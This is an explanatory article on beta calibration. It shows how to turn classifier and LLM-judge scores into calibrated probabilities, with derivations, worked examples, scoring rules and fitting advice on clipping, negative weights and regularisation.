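# Beta calibration: turning classifier and judge scores into probabilities, and combining them

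## What it means for a score to be calibrated

Beta calibration is a statistical method for correcting the probabilities that a two-class classifier gives. Meelis Kull, Telmo Silva Filho and Peter Flach published it in 2017. A two-class classifier is a program that sorts cases into two groups, such as spam and ordinary mail. For each case it usually gives a score, which is a number between 0 and 1 for one of the groups, by convention the positive class. Many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but don't match how often cases are actually positive, and calibration methods try to correct these scores afterward. The same problem occurs with judges, meaning models or people that evaluate an answer. The judge is now often a language model that grades another model's output and gives a score such as 0.9 for "this answer is correct".

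Suppose judges A and B both report 0.9 for the same answer. When A reports 0.9, the answer is correct 90% of the time, but when B does, it is correct only 70% of the time. The average of the two reports is 0.9, but B's contribution to it should have been 0.7. This error matters when someone uses the score to make a decision. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard rule for such decisions: if accepting a bad answer is four times as bad as rejecting a good one, accept only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. B's report of 0.9 passes this threshold, although the 0.7 it should have reported does not.

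Language-model judges tend to be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models pick the better of two answers and state their confidence. For several models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-4o, stated confidence clustered between 90% and 100%, while accuracy was well below that.

A forecaster is calibrated when, among the cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out positive. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s, where Y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so the forecasts in that range were slightly too low. This kind of error can only be detected across many forecasts.

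A calibration map is a function that turns a score into a corrected probability. For judge B, it would turn 0.9 into 0.7 and also give a probability for every other score B might report. Methods differ mainly in the map shapes they allow. Beta calibration fits a curve with three parameters, Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function.

Fitting a map of any shape requires scored examples whose true labels are known. These make up the calibration set, and they must not have been used to train the classifier. Suppose a decision tree is grown until it classifies every training example correctly. It gives 1 to every positive and 0 to every negative, so its scores are perfectly calibrated on those examples, and a map fitted to them would change nothing. On new cases, a score of 1 may be right only four times in five, so the map should turn it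 into 0.8.

Holding examples back is a problem when there are few of them. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, John Platt's remedy was to split the data into three parts, train the classifier on two, fit the map on the third, and repeat until each part had been used to fit a map. A new case then goes through all three pairs of classifier and map, and the final estimate is the average of the results. An off-the-shelf language model may have had no training on the task, but tuning its prompt on labelled answers uses them up in much the same way as training does.

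### Calibration and ranking

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. But these forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella, because they are the same for wet and dry days. The 30% is the base rate, the share of positive cases in the population.

Calibration is different from the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. That ability is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with half credit for ties. The town forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. A classifier that gave 0.52 to every positive case and 0.51 to every negative one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, even though its probabilities would be very poorly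 calibrated.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language-model judges, proves that a strictly increasing calibration map leaves the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which such a map preserves. This kind of calibration can therefore make a judge's scores more accurate as probabilities, but it can't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones.

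Some scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, most of them small, write two solutions to each problem, choose between them and state a confidence. Three other language models supplied the reference answer by majority vote. Across 17,420 predictions, average confidence was only 0.005 higher on right choices than on wrong ones, and it was lower in 21 of the 52 model-dataset pairs. An increasing map fitted to scores like these would turn them into probabilities near the base rate, like the town forecaster's.

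### Three measures of error

Log-loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. (Glenn Brier's 1950 definition sums over both classes and so is twice as large; the halved form is now common.) Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the forecasts into bins by size, then averages the gap between the mean forecast and the share of positives in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Lower values are better for all three measures.

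Suppose judges A and B each assess ten answers and report 0.9 confidence every time. A judges nine correctly and B judges seven correctly. A's log-loss is (9 × 0.105 + 1 × 2.303)/10 = 0.325, and its Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81)/10 = 0.09. All ten forecasts fall in one bin, so each judge's ECE is the gap between 0.9 and the share it judged correctly.

| Forecasts | Log-loss | Brier score | ECE |
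|---|---|---|---|
| A reports 0.9, 9 of 10 correct | 0.325 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B reports 0.9, 7 of 10 correct | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B after a map sends 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Someone reports 0.5 on B's ten answers | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Although B is right seven times in ten, its log-loss is worse than if it had predicted 0.5 every time. The calibration map fixes this, but B still doesn't match A, because a calibrated 0.7 is less informative than a calibrated 0.9.

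Expected log-loss and the expected Brier score are each lowest only when the forecaster states the true probability. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which equals (p−q)² + q(1−q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The expected log-loss is −q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero also gives p = q. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper.

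Because of the leftover term q(1−q), a Brier score does not measure calibration alone. In a simulation in *From Uncertainty to Precision* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024), even the true probabilities had a Brier score above 0.23. A blind guess among four options has q = 0.25, so someone who guesses and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial language models on four-way questions, and five of them scored worse than 0.1875. One of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 55% of the questions correctly, but its confidence was so inflated that its Brier score was 0.367, nearly twice the guesser's.

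Of the two, log-loss penalizes false certainty much more heavily. A forecast of exactly 0 for something that then happens gets an infinite loss, so Afrin and Shihab clip all forecasts to at least one millionth away from 0 and 1. A mistake made with the highest allowed certainty then gets a loss of 13.8, compared with 2.3 for a mistaken forecast of 0.9. In their main experiment, on eight small open models, a one-parameter correction fitted on a different task cut the mean log-loss by 3.87. Forecasting 0.5 every time gives a log-loss of only 0.693, so the raw scores must have included many confident errors.

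ECE has no such guarantee of honesty, and its value depends on how the forecasts are binned. Flach's teaching slides, *Classifier Calibration, Why and How?*, use eight rain forecasts: 0.1 twice (no rain either time), 0.4 twice (rain once), 0.7 three times (rain twice) and 0.9 once (rain). With one bin for each stated value, the ECE is (2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.033 + 1 × 0.1)/8 = 0.075. If the same forecasts are put into only two bins, split at 0.5, the average forecasts are 0.25 and 0.75, the shares of rain are also 0.25 and 0.75, and the ECE is zero.

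If we replace all eight forecasts with 0.5, the base rate, they all fall in one bin. The average forecast in that bin equals the share of rain, so the ECE is zero however we draw the bins. By ECE, the constant forecast is at least as good as the real forecasts, and with four bins it is better. But the real forecasts have the better Brier score, 0.153 compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast.

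More data does not fix this. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the cases' true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states each probability exactly almost never repeats a number, so without binning, each forecast is compared with a single outcome and the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Wide bins lower the truthful forecaster's ECE, but the constant forecaster's is still lower. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence unless a log-loss or Brier score is reported with it, though a very high ECE is still a bad sign.

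### Base rates, likelihood ratios and log-odds

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) found that the stated confidence of the judge J1 Llama 8B had an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench. The paper attributes the difference to RewardBench being easier, since a judge that is nearly always confident looks calibrated wherever it is nearly always right. Calibration depends on the population of cases as well as the judge, so a map from scores to probabilities fitted on one population can be wrong for another.

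The simplest way for populations to differ is in their base rate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds that a case is positive, p/(1−p), after an observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is for a positive case than for a negative one.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents handling simulated medical records and asked six language-model judges to flag the faulty runs. Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the faulty runs and 3% of the correct ones, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 85/3, or about 28.3. If 1% of runs are faulty, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99 before a warning and 28.3 to 99 after it. That is a probability of 22%, so most warnings would be false alarms. Ghafouri reports 25% for the strongest judge. The difference looks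 like rounding, since a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, which rounds to 3%, gives 25%. If 5% of runs are faulty, the reported figure is 63%.

If someone had calibrated this judge on a set in which half the runs were faulty, the map would have given a run with a warning a 97% probability of being faulty. That figure is correct for the calibration set but far too high for a hospital where one run in a hundred is faulty.

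Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below. A 1% base rate has log-odds of −4.60, the warning adds ln 28.3 = 3.34, and the total of −1.25 converts back to a probability of 22%. A warning from another judge with the same error rates would add a further 3.34, bringing the total to 2.09, or 89%, if the two judges err independently, which is a strong assumption for language models.

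Overconfident scores distort the sum of log-odds. Suppose half of all answers are correct, so the base rate adds nothing to the sum. A score of 0.9 adds 2.20, which is right for judge A. Judge B's 0.9 should count as 0.7, which adds only 0.85, so using the raw score gives B's evidence about two and a half times its proper weight.

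## The three-parameter curve and the shapes it can take

A calibration set rarely has enough examples to determine a curve of arbitrary shape, so a method with few parameters has to restrict the possible shapes in advance. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) made an assumption about how scores are distributed among positive cases and among negative cases, then used Bayes' rule to derive the map from scores to probabilities. Their longer paper, *Beyond sigmoids* (2017), repeats the derivation and adds examples.

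The assumption is that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, which is a family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. The more familiar normal distribution suits scores less well because it extends to infinity in both directions. The density of a beta distribution, which measures how thickly scores cluster around a value s, is

s^(α−1) · (1−s)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

Here α and β are positive numbers that set the shape, and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total area 1. With α = β = 1, all scores are equally common. A larger α shifts most of the scores towards 1, and a larger β shifts them towards 0. If both are below 1, the scores cluster near 0 and 1.

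### From two distributions to one curve

Suppose the scores of positive cases have parameters α1 and β1, and those of negative cases have α0 and β0. The likelihood ratio of a score is the positive density divided by the negative density:

LR(s) = [s^(α1−1) · (1−s)^(β1−1) / B(α1, β1)] ÷ [s^(α0−1) · (1−s)^(β0−1) / B(α0, β0)]

Dividing powers of s subtracts their exponents, which leaves s^(α1−α0). The powers of 1−s leave (1−s)^(β1−β0), which is the same as dividing by (1−s)^(β0−β1). The two constants combine into B(α0, β0)/B(α1, β1), and Kull and colleagues write this number as e^c. With a = α1 − α0 and b = β0 − β1, the ratio becomes

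LR(s) = e^c · s^a / (1−s)^b

If positive and negative cases are equally common, the odds before seeing the score are 1, so the likelihood ratio is also the odds afterwards. The calibrated probability p is then the odds divided by one plus the odds. In log-odds, the map is

ln(p/(1−p)) = c + a · ln s − b · ln(1−s)

For example, let the positive scores have α = 3 and β = 1, which gives a density of 3s², and let the negative scores have α = 1 and β = 2, which gives 2(1−s). Then a = 2, b = 1 and e^c = 1.5. At a score of 0.8 the densities are 1.92 and 0.40. Their ratio is 4.8, so the calibrated probability is 4.8/5.8, or 0.83. At a score of 0.5 the ratio is 0.75 and the probability is 0.43.

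Kull and colleagues also require a and b to be at least 0, so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The curve would fall at the low end if a were negative, and at the high end if b were negative.

### Only the ratio matters

Beta calibration assumes only that the ratio of the two score densities has the same form as a ratio of beta densities. This is a much weaker assumption than the derivation suggests, because the scores themselves don't have to follow beta distributions. If we multiply both densities in the example by the same function of s, however irregular, and rescale each to have area 1, in general neither is still a beta distribution. Their ratio still has a = 2 and b = 1, and only c can change.

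Kull and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. On two datasets, the beta distributions they matched to the scores of negative examples fitted the histograms badly, but the probabilities computed from those distributions were close to those from a curve fitted directly. This is a visual comparison of two graphs, but the algebra doesn't depend on it.

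Modelling the two distributions separately can also give a curve with the wrong shape. For logistic regression scores on the glass dataset, the curve fell at high scores, where it should have risen. Beta calibration instead fits a, b and c directly to the labels, using a form of logistic regression.

Conversely, every curve with a and b above 0 is the ratio of some pair of beta densities. The printed proof gives one limit as 0 when it is infinite, but the claim is true. To see this, set α0 = 1, α1 = 1 + a, β1 = M and β0 = M + b. As M increases from 0, B(α1, β1)/B(α0, β0) falls continuously from infinity toward 0, so it equals the required e^(−c) at some M.

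### What a, b and c do

The effect of a and b is easiest to see with log-odds on both axes. If the log-odds of the score rise by a small amount, the log-odds of the calibrated probability rise by that amount times

a(1−s) + bs

This multiplier is close to a for scores near 0, close to b for scores near 1, and the average of a and b at 0.5. A multiplier of 1 leaves differences between scores unchanged, a smaller one shrinks them, and a larger one stretches them. So a mainly controls how much the curve shrinks or stretches differences among low scores, and b does the same for high scores.

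The third parameter, c, adds the same amount to the log-odds at every score, so raising c by 0.69 doubles the odds. Silva Filho and colleagues call a and b shape parameters and c a location parameter.

When a and b differ, c is hard to read on its own, because c = 0 no longer means that 0.5 stays at 0.5. Kull and colleagues therefore offer a second form that uses the midpoint m, the score that the map sends to exactly 0.5:

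odds = [s^a / (1−s)^b] ÷ [m^a / (1−m)^b]

The two forms describe the same curves, with c = b · ln(1−m) − a · ln m.

A single known correction can't determine three parameters. Suppose Judge B's score of 0.9 should have been 0.7. The curve with a = b = 0.386 and c = 0 makes that correction, and so does the curve with a = b = 1 and c = −1.35. But the first turns a score of 0.1 into 0.30, while the second turns it into 0.03. If a judge's scores nearly all lie between 0.9 and 1, its calibration set contains almost no information about a, and the curve's values at low scores are mostly guesswork.

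### The main shapes

The table shows what five curves do to the same five scores.

| Curve | a | b | c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.9999 |
| Inverse sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.909 |
| Bowed below the diagonal | 1 | 1 | −1.10 | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.971 |
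| Asymmetric | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.270 | 0.667 | 0.968 | 0.999 |

The identity curve leaves every score unchanged, which is right for a classifier that is already calibrated. When a and b are equal and above 1, the curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat near the ends and steep in the middle. It pushes scores away from the middle, which corrects an underconfident classifier. When a and b are equal and below 1, the curve is an inverse sigmoid, steep near the ends and flat in the middle. It pulls extreme scores inward, which corrects an overconfident classifier.

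Both patterns occur in practice, even among programs that share a name. Kull and colleagues compared two versions of Adaboost, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple rules, on heart-statlog, a dataset of 270 cases. The original version pushed its scores towards 0 and 1, while the version in the software library Scikit-learn pulled them towards 0.5. The direction of the correction therefore has to be determined from the data rather than from the algorithm's name.

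The asymmetric row has a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. At a score of 0.1, the odds are 0.1^0.5/0.9^1.5 = 0.316/0.854 = 0.370, which is a probability of 0.270. At 0.5, the odds are 2 and the probability is 0.667. At 0.9, the odds are 0.949/0.0316 = 30 and the probability is 0.968. The probability reaches 0.5 at a score of 0.318 and is higher for any score above that. This curve would suit a judge that rejects answers too confidently and accepts them too cautiously, because it raises both low and high scores.

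No curve with a = b can reproduce this one. The only one that also maps 0.1 to 0.270 and 0.9 to 0.968 has a = b = 1 and c = 1.20, but it maps 0.5 to 0.769 instead of 0.667, and 0.01 to 0.033 instead of 0.092. For a score of 0.01, it would put the chance that the answer is correct at about a third of its true value.

### Counting the same evidence three times

Kull and colleagues give one case in which the beta curve is exactly the right correction. Naive Bayes is a classifier that multiplies the likelihood ratios of its inputs as if they were independent within each class. Suppose half of all cases are positive and the classifier's three inputs are all copies of one calibrated signal. When the signal is 0.7, its odds are 7/3. Naive Bayes cubes these odds to get (7/3)³ = 12.7 and outputs a probability of 12.7/13.7 = 0.927. The two extra copies add no information, so the correct probability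 is still 0.7.

A beta curve with a = b = 1/3 and c = 0 corrects the overcounting by taking the cube root of the odds. It turns 0.927 back into 0.7 and restores every other value of the signal. With k copies, the right values are a = b = 1/k. Kull and colleagues conclude that beta calibration can repair some kinds of overcounting, both in naive Bayes and in boosting methods such as Adaboost.

The repair is exact only because every case has the same number of copies. If some cases had three copies of one signal and others had three independent signals, a score of 0.927 could come from either kind. The right probability would be 0.7 for the first kind and 0.927 for the second, but any calibration map would give both the same number because its only input is the score.

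### The base rate goes into c

The derivation assumed that positive and negative cases are equally common, which is rarely true. For any other base rate π, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratio by π/(1−π). That factor is the same for every score, so its only effect is to add ln(π/(1−π)) to c.

In the first worked example, e^c was 1.5 and a score of 0.8 meant a probability of 0.83. If only 20% of cases are positive, the prior odds are 0.25, e^c falls to 0.375, and the same score means a probability of 0.55. Fitting the curve to labelled examples makes this adjustment automatically, because the fitted c includes the base rate of the calibration set.

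Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) made this formal in *Beyond temperature scaling*, which also extends the method to more than two classes. They replaced the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes it to several classes, and included the base rates in the derivation. They then proved that the resulting family of maps is the same as one with freely fitted intercepts and no explicit base rates. With two classes, this family is the beta family.

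If the base rate changes but the scores within each class keep the same distribution, c has to be adjusted and a and b stay the same. For example, moving a curve from a population where half the cases are positive to one where 1% are means subtracting 4.60 from c. The midpoint m changes with c, so its value is also specific to one population.

### What the curve cannot follow

The curve is smooth, and the multiplier a(1−s) + bs limits its shape. As the score rises from 0 to 1, the multiplier moves steadily from a to b. The curve can therefore shrink differences at one end of the scale and stretch them at the other, but it can't shrink them at both ends and stretch them in the middle. Unless the curve is the identity, it crosses the diagonal, where the output equals the score, at most twice between 0 and 1, or at most once if a = b.

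Real classifiers can need a more complicated map. Silva Filho and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated data and found it underconfident below about 0.1 and above about 0.65, and mostly overconfident in between. Calibration has to move overconfident scores towards 0.5 and underconfident ones away from it. Taken at face value, this pattern needs a map that crosses the diagonal three times, near 0.1, 0.5 and 0.65, which no beta curve does. Beta calibration improved the scores above about 0.6 but did not correct the whole range. For badly distorted scores that need a complicated map, the survey recommends methods that assume no particular shape.

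Whenever a and b are above 0, the curve also sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. If a judge is wrong one time in ten even when its score is 1, the correct curve levels off at 0.9, and a beta curve can do that only with b = 0. Its ceiling is then e^c/(1+e^c), so c has to be 2.20, leaving only a to shape the rest of the curve. With both a and b at 0, the curve is a flat line at the base rate, like the town forecaster's constant 30%.

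These limits also affect how well the curve can diagnose miscalibration. Kull and colleagues built a statistical test that measures the area between the fitted curve and the diagonal. A large area is evidence that the classifier is miscalibrated, but a small area is weaker evidence that it is calibrated, because the true map could wind around the diagonal while the best-fitting beta curve lies close to it. Kull and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, calling the beta family "quite restrictive".

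### The two-parameter version and its history in psychology

With a = b, the multiplier is the same at every score, and the map is a straight line in log-odds:

ln(p/(1−p)) = a · ln(s/(1−s)) + c

Kull and colleagues prove that this two-parameter version is the same as Platt scaling with the log-odds of the score as its input. If c is also fixed at 0, one parameter remains, and the method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant and is commonly used to correct neural networks. Kull and colleagues also test a different two-parameter version, which leaves a and b free and fixes the midpoint at 0.5.

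Psychologists used this line long before 2017 to describe how people distort probabilities, and called it the linear-in-log-odds model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites Tversky and Fox (1995) and Gonzalez and Wu (1999) as examples. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) lists the model among the classic accounts of this distortion, which typically follows an inverse-S curve. *Ubiquitous Log Odds* (Zhang and Maloney, 2012) found very similar patterns in perception, movement and reasoning.

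In that work the line usually maps the true probability to the perceived one, while calibration needs the reverse. The inverse of a line with slope a and intercept c is a line with slope 1/a and intercept −c/a, so the same family works in both directions. For example, if a person's perceived log-odds are always half the true ones, an event with a true probability of 0.9 feels like 0.75, and a map with a = b = 2 turns 0.75 back into 0.9. When a and b are unequal, the inverse generally falls outside the beta family.

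More recent work uses the line directly as a calibration map. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* fits it to people's judgments of whether a cell is a blast (an immature blood cell) and lets the slope and intercept vary from person to person. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses it to adjust probability forecasts, and *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends it to several categories. The bounded log-odds model, a rival in psychology, cuts off the log-odds at a lower and an upper limit before transforming them. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* calls this model the most quantitatively successful account so far.

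### Signs, symbols and similar names

Papers on the beta curve use different sign conventions for b. Afrin and Shihab follow the original convention, which subtracts b · ln(1−s), and keep both a and b between 0 and 50. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), a study of panels of judges, adds the term instead, so b is normally negative.

| Source | Log-odds of the corrected probability | Values that change nothing |
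|---|---|---|
| Kull and colleagues | a · ln s − b · ln(1−s) + c | a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 |
| Li | a · ln s + b · ln(1−s) + c | a = 1, b = −1, c = 0 |
| *Boldness-Recalibration* | γ · ln(s/(1−s)) + ln δ | γ = 1, δ = 1 |

Mixing up the first two conventions badly distorts the probabilities. If someone puts Li's identity values, (1, −1, 0), into the original formula, the odds become s(1−s). Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both become probabilities of 0.083, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.2, the maximum.

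Several other methods are named after the beta distribution but use it for a different purpose. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (Qu, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents BetaConform, which estimates how often a panel of language-model judges reaches the right verdict by majority vote. It models the number of correct judges per question with a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy questions and one for hard ones. (A beta-binomial distribution describes the number of successes when the chance of success itself varies according to a beta distribution.) The main result is an error rate for the panel on a whole dataset, and the method doesn't turn the score of an individual answer into a probability.

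The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator does correct individual forecasts, but it uses a different method. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about a billion parameters to take a forecasting question and another model's initial estimate and output a mixture of five beta distributions over the event's probability. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures how uncertain that forecast is. They trained the calibrator on human forecasts as well as outcomes. Because the question is part of the input, two initial estimates of 0.8 can receive different corrections, whereas beta calibration gives every 0.8 the same correction.

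The beta-transformed linear pool is a different method, which averages several forecasts and passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The word "beta" can also refer to two things within one pipeline. Li uses a beta distribution to describe the uncertainty about each judge's accuracy, combines the verdicts, and then applies beta calibration to the result.

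## Fitting the curve to labelled examples

Any program for logistic regression can fit the beta curve. Logistic regression is a standard method that models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a constant plus a weighted sum of features. It picks the constant and the weights that give the lowest log-loss on the labelled examples. Kull and colleagues pointed out that the beta map already has this form:

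ln(p/(1−p)) = c + a · [ln s] + b · [−ln(1−s)]

The two bracketed quantities are the features, a and b are their weights, and c is the constant. The log-loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in a, b and c, so a fitting program can't get stuck in a false minimum. Kull and colleagues found the fit slightly slower than Platt scaling, but usually orders of magnitude faster than training the classifier.

The whole procedure has six steps:

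1. Collect scores and true labels for examples that played no part in training the classifier or tuning the judge's prompt.
2. Move scores of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward, because their logarithms would be infinite.
3. For each score, compute ln s and −ln(1−s).
4. Run a logistic regression of the label on these two features, with a constant and no penalty on the weights.
5. If a or b is negative, drop its feature and run the regression again.
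6. For a new score, repeat steps 2 and 3 and compute p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L = c + a · ln s − b · ln(1−s).

### A worked example

Suppose a judge has scored 100 answers and used only four different scores, 25 times each. People then check which answers are correct.

| Score | ln s | −ln(1−s) | Correct, out of 25 | Share correct | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.105 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.226 |
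| 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.357 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.316 |
| 0.7 | −0.357 | 1.204 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.524 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 2.303 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.734 |

The regression gives a = 0.240, b = 0.782 and c = −0.762. For a score of 0.9, the log-odds are −0.762 + 0.240 × (−0.105) + 0.782 × 2.303 = 1.01, which is a probability of 0.73. The curve also gives probabilities for scores that the judge never used, such as 0.8, which has log-odds of 0.44 and a probability of 0.61.

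The fitted probabilities differ a little from the observed shares because three parameters can't match four arbitrary shares. But they add up to the number of correct answers, 25 × (0.226 + 0.316 + 0.524 + 0.734) = 45. This is always true of an unpenalised logistic regression with a constant, so the average fitted probability equals the base rate of the calibration set.

The map lowers the log-loss on these 100 answers from 0.669 to 0.607. This comparison is biased in the map's favour because its parameters were fitted to the same answers. A fair comparison requires labelled answers that were not used in the fit.

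### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

Beta calibration takes the logarithms of a score s and of 1−s, so a score of exactly 0 or 1 produces minus infinity. Language-model judges often give such scores. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces scores below some small ε with ε and scores above 1−ε with 1−ε. The choice of ε can change the fitted curve considerably.

Take a judge that gives each of the scores 0.1, 0.5 and 1 to 20 answers, of which 4, 8 and 16 are correct. Three parameters can match three shares exactly, so the fitted curve gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 at these scores whatever the value of ε. In between, it depends heavily on ε:

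| Clipping value ε | −ln(1−s) for a score of 1 | b | Probability for 0.9 | Probability for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.230 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.041 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

With the smaller ε, the certain scores have such extreme feature values that a tiny b is enough to fit them. The curve then stays almost flat until the score is just below 1.

Li clips scores at 0.001 and 0.999, while Marinho, in *Package 'probcal'*, a 2026 library for the statistical language R, uses an ε of 10⁻¹⁵ by default. A sensible ε depends on how precisely the judge reports its scores. If a judge rounds to two decimals, a reported 1 means a score above 0.995, so an ε of a few thousandths is easier to defend than 10⁻¹⁵. If many scores are exactly 1, another option is to leave those examples out of the fit and use the fraction of them that were correct as their probability.

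### Negative weights

Ordinary logistic regression can return negative values for a and b. Suppose the judge gives each of the scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 20 answers, of which 6, 5 and 16 respectively are correct. The share correct dips slightly at 0.5, perhaps by chance. The regression fits this dip with a = −0.83 and b = 1.85. Below 0.1, the fitted curve rises steeply as the score falls, so an answer scored 0.01 gets a 71% chance of being correct.

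Dropping ln s and refitting gives a = 0, b = 1.12 and c = −1.37. Scores of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 now get probabilities of 0.20, 0.22, 0.36 and 0.77. If the remaining weight were also negative, dropping it would leave a constant probability equal to the base rate. Because the log-loss is convex, this procedure finds the same curve as a regression that requires a and b to be at least 0.

Kull and colleagues report that negative weights never occurred in their experiments. Negative weights are more likely when there are few labels or the scores fall in a narrow range, and some software doesn't check for them. Marinho's fit doesn't impose the constraints, according to its documentation, and the source code of nestkit, a Python library, contains no check either.

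### Scores on other scales

Some classifiers don't produce numbers between 0 and 1. A support vector machine, for instance, gives a signed distance x from the boundary between the classes. Kull and colleagues map such values to the range 0 to 1 with the logistic function, s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and then fit the beta curve. The log-odds of s are x, so the two-parameter version with a = b is Platt scaling applied to the original distance.

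Any strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1 is allowed, but the choice affects the result. The logistic function would turn grades of 50 and 90 out of 100 into numbers so close to 1 that clipping at 10⁻¹⁵ would make them identical. For grades from 1 to 10, a simple choice is (grade − 0.5)/10, which runs from 0.05 to 0.95 and needs no clipping.

### When labels are few

If the classifier still has to be trained, it and the map must share the labels. Cross-fitting, the three-way split that Platt used, uses every label both to train a classifier and to fit a map, but with 90 labels each map uses only 30. Kull and colleagues used this scheme throughout their experiments. Another option is to pool the 90 held-out scores, fit one map to all of them, and retrain the classifier on all 90 examples. That map is fitted to three times as many labels, but its scores come from three classifiers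 that differ slightly from the final one.

A judge that needs no training doesn't have this problem, so all the labelled examples can be used to fit the map. Cross-validation is useful only for measuring how well the map works. Marinho's package divides the examples into five folds by default and predicts each fold with a map fitted on the other four. It stores these predictions for evaluation and fits the final map on all the examples. The package never retrains the classifier, so if the classifier was trained on the same examples, the evaluation results will still look too good.

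The difference between a and b is the hardest thing to learn from few labels. Both features rise with the score, so a larger a can largely make up for a smaller b. In the worked example with 100 answers, a and b each have a standard error (the typical error due to the random choice of examples) of about 0.54, while their average, 0.51, has a standard error of only 0.14. The labels therefore show clearly that the judge is overconfident, but barely show whether its high or low scores need more correction.

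With very few labels, there may be no best fit. If every correct answer in the calibration set scores higher than every incorrect one, a steeper curve always lowers the log-loss, so the weights grow without limit and the map approaches a step from 0 to 1.

### Which way a penalty pulls

Regularisation addresses both problems by adding a penalty for extreme parameters to the log-loss. The usual penalty, called L2 or ridge, is proportional to a² + b². It pulls both weights towards 0, where the beta curve is a flat line at the base rate.

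This penalty is easy to apply by accident, because scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* includes it by default. A setting called C controls its strength, with a default of 1, and smaller values mean a stronger penalty. These are the results for the 100 answers in the worked example:

| Penalty | a | b | Probability for 0.1 | Probability for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
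| Towards 0, C = 1 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Towards 0, C = 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Towards 0, unlimited strength | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Towards the identity, unlimited strength | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

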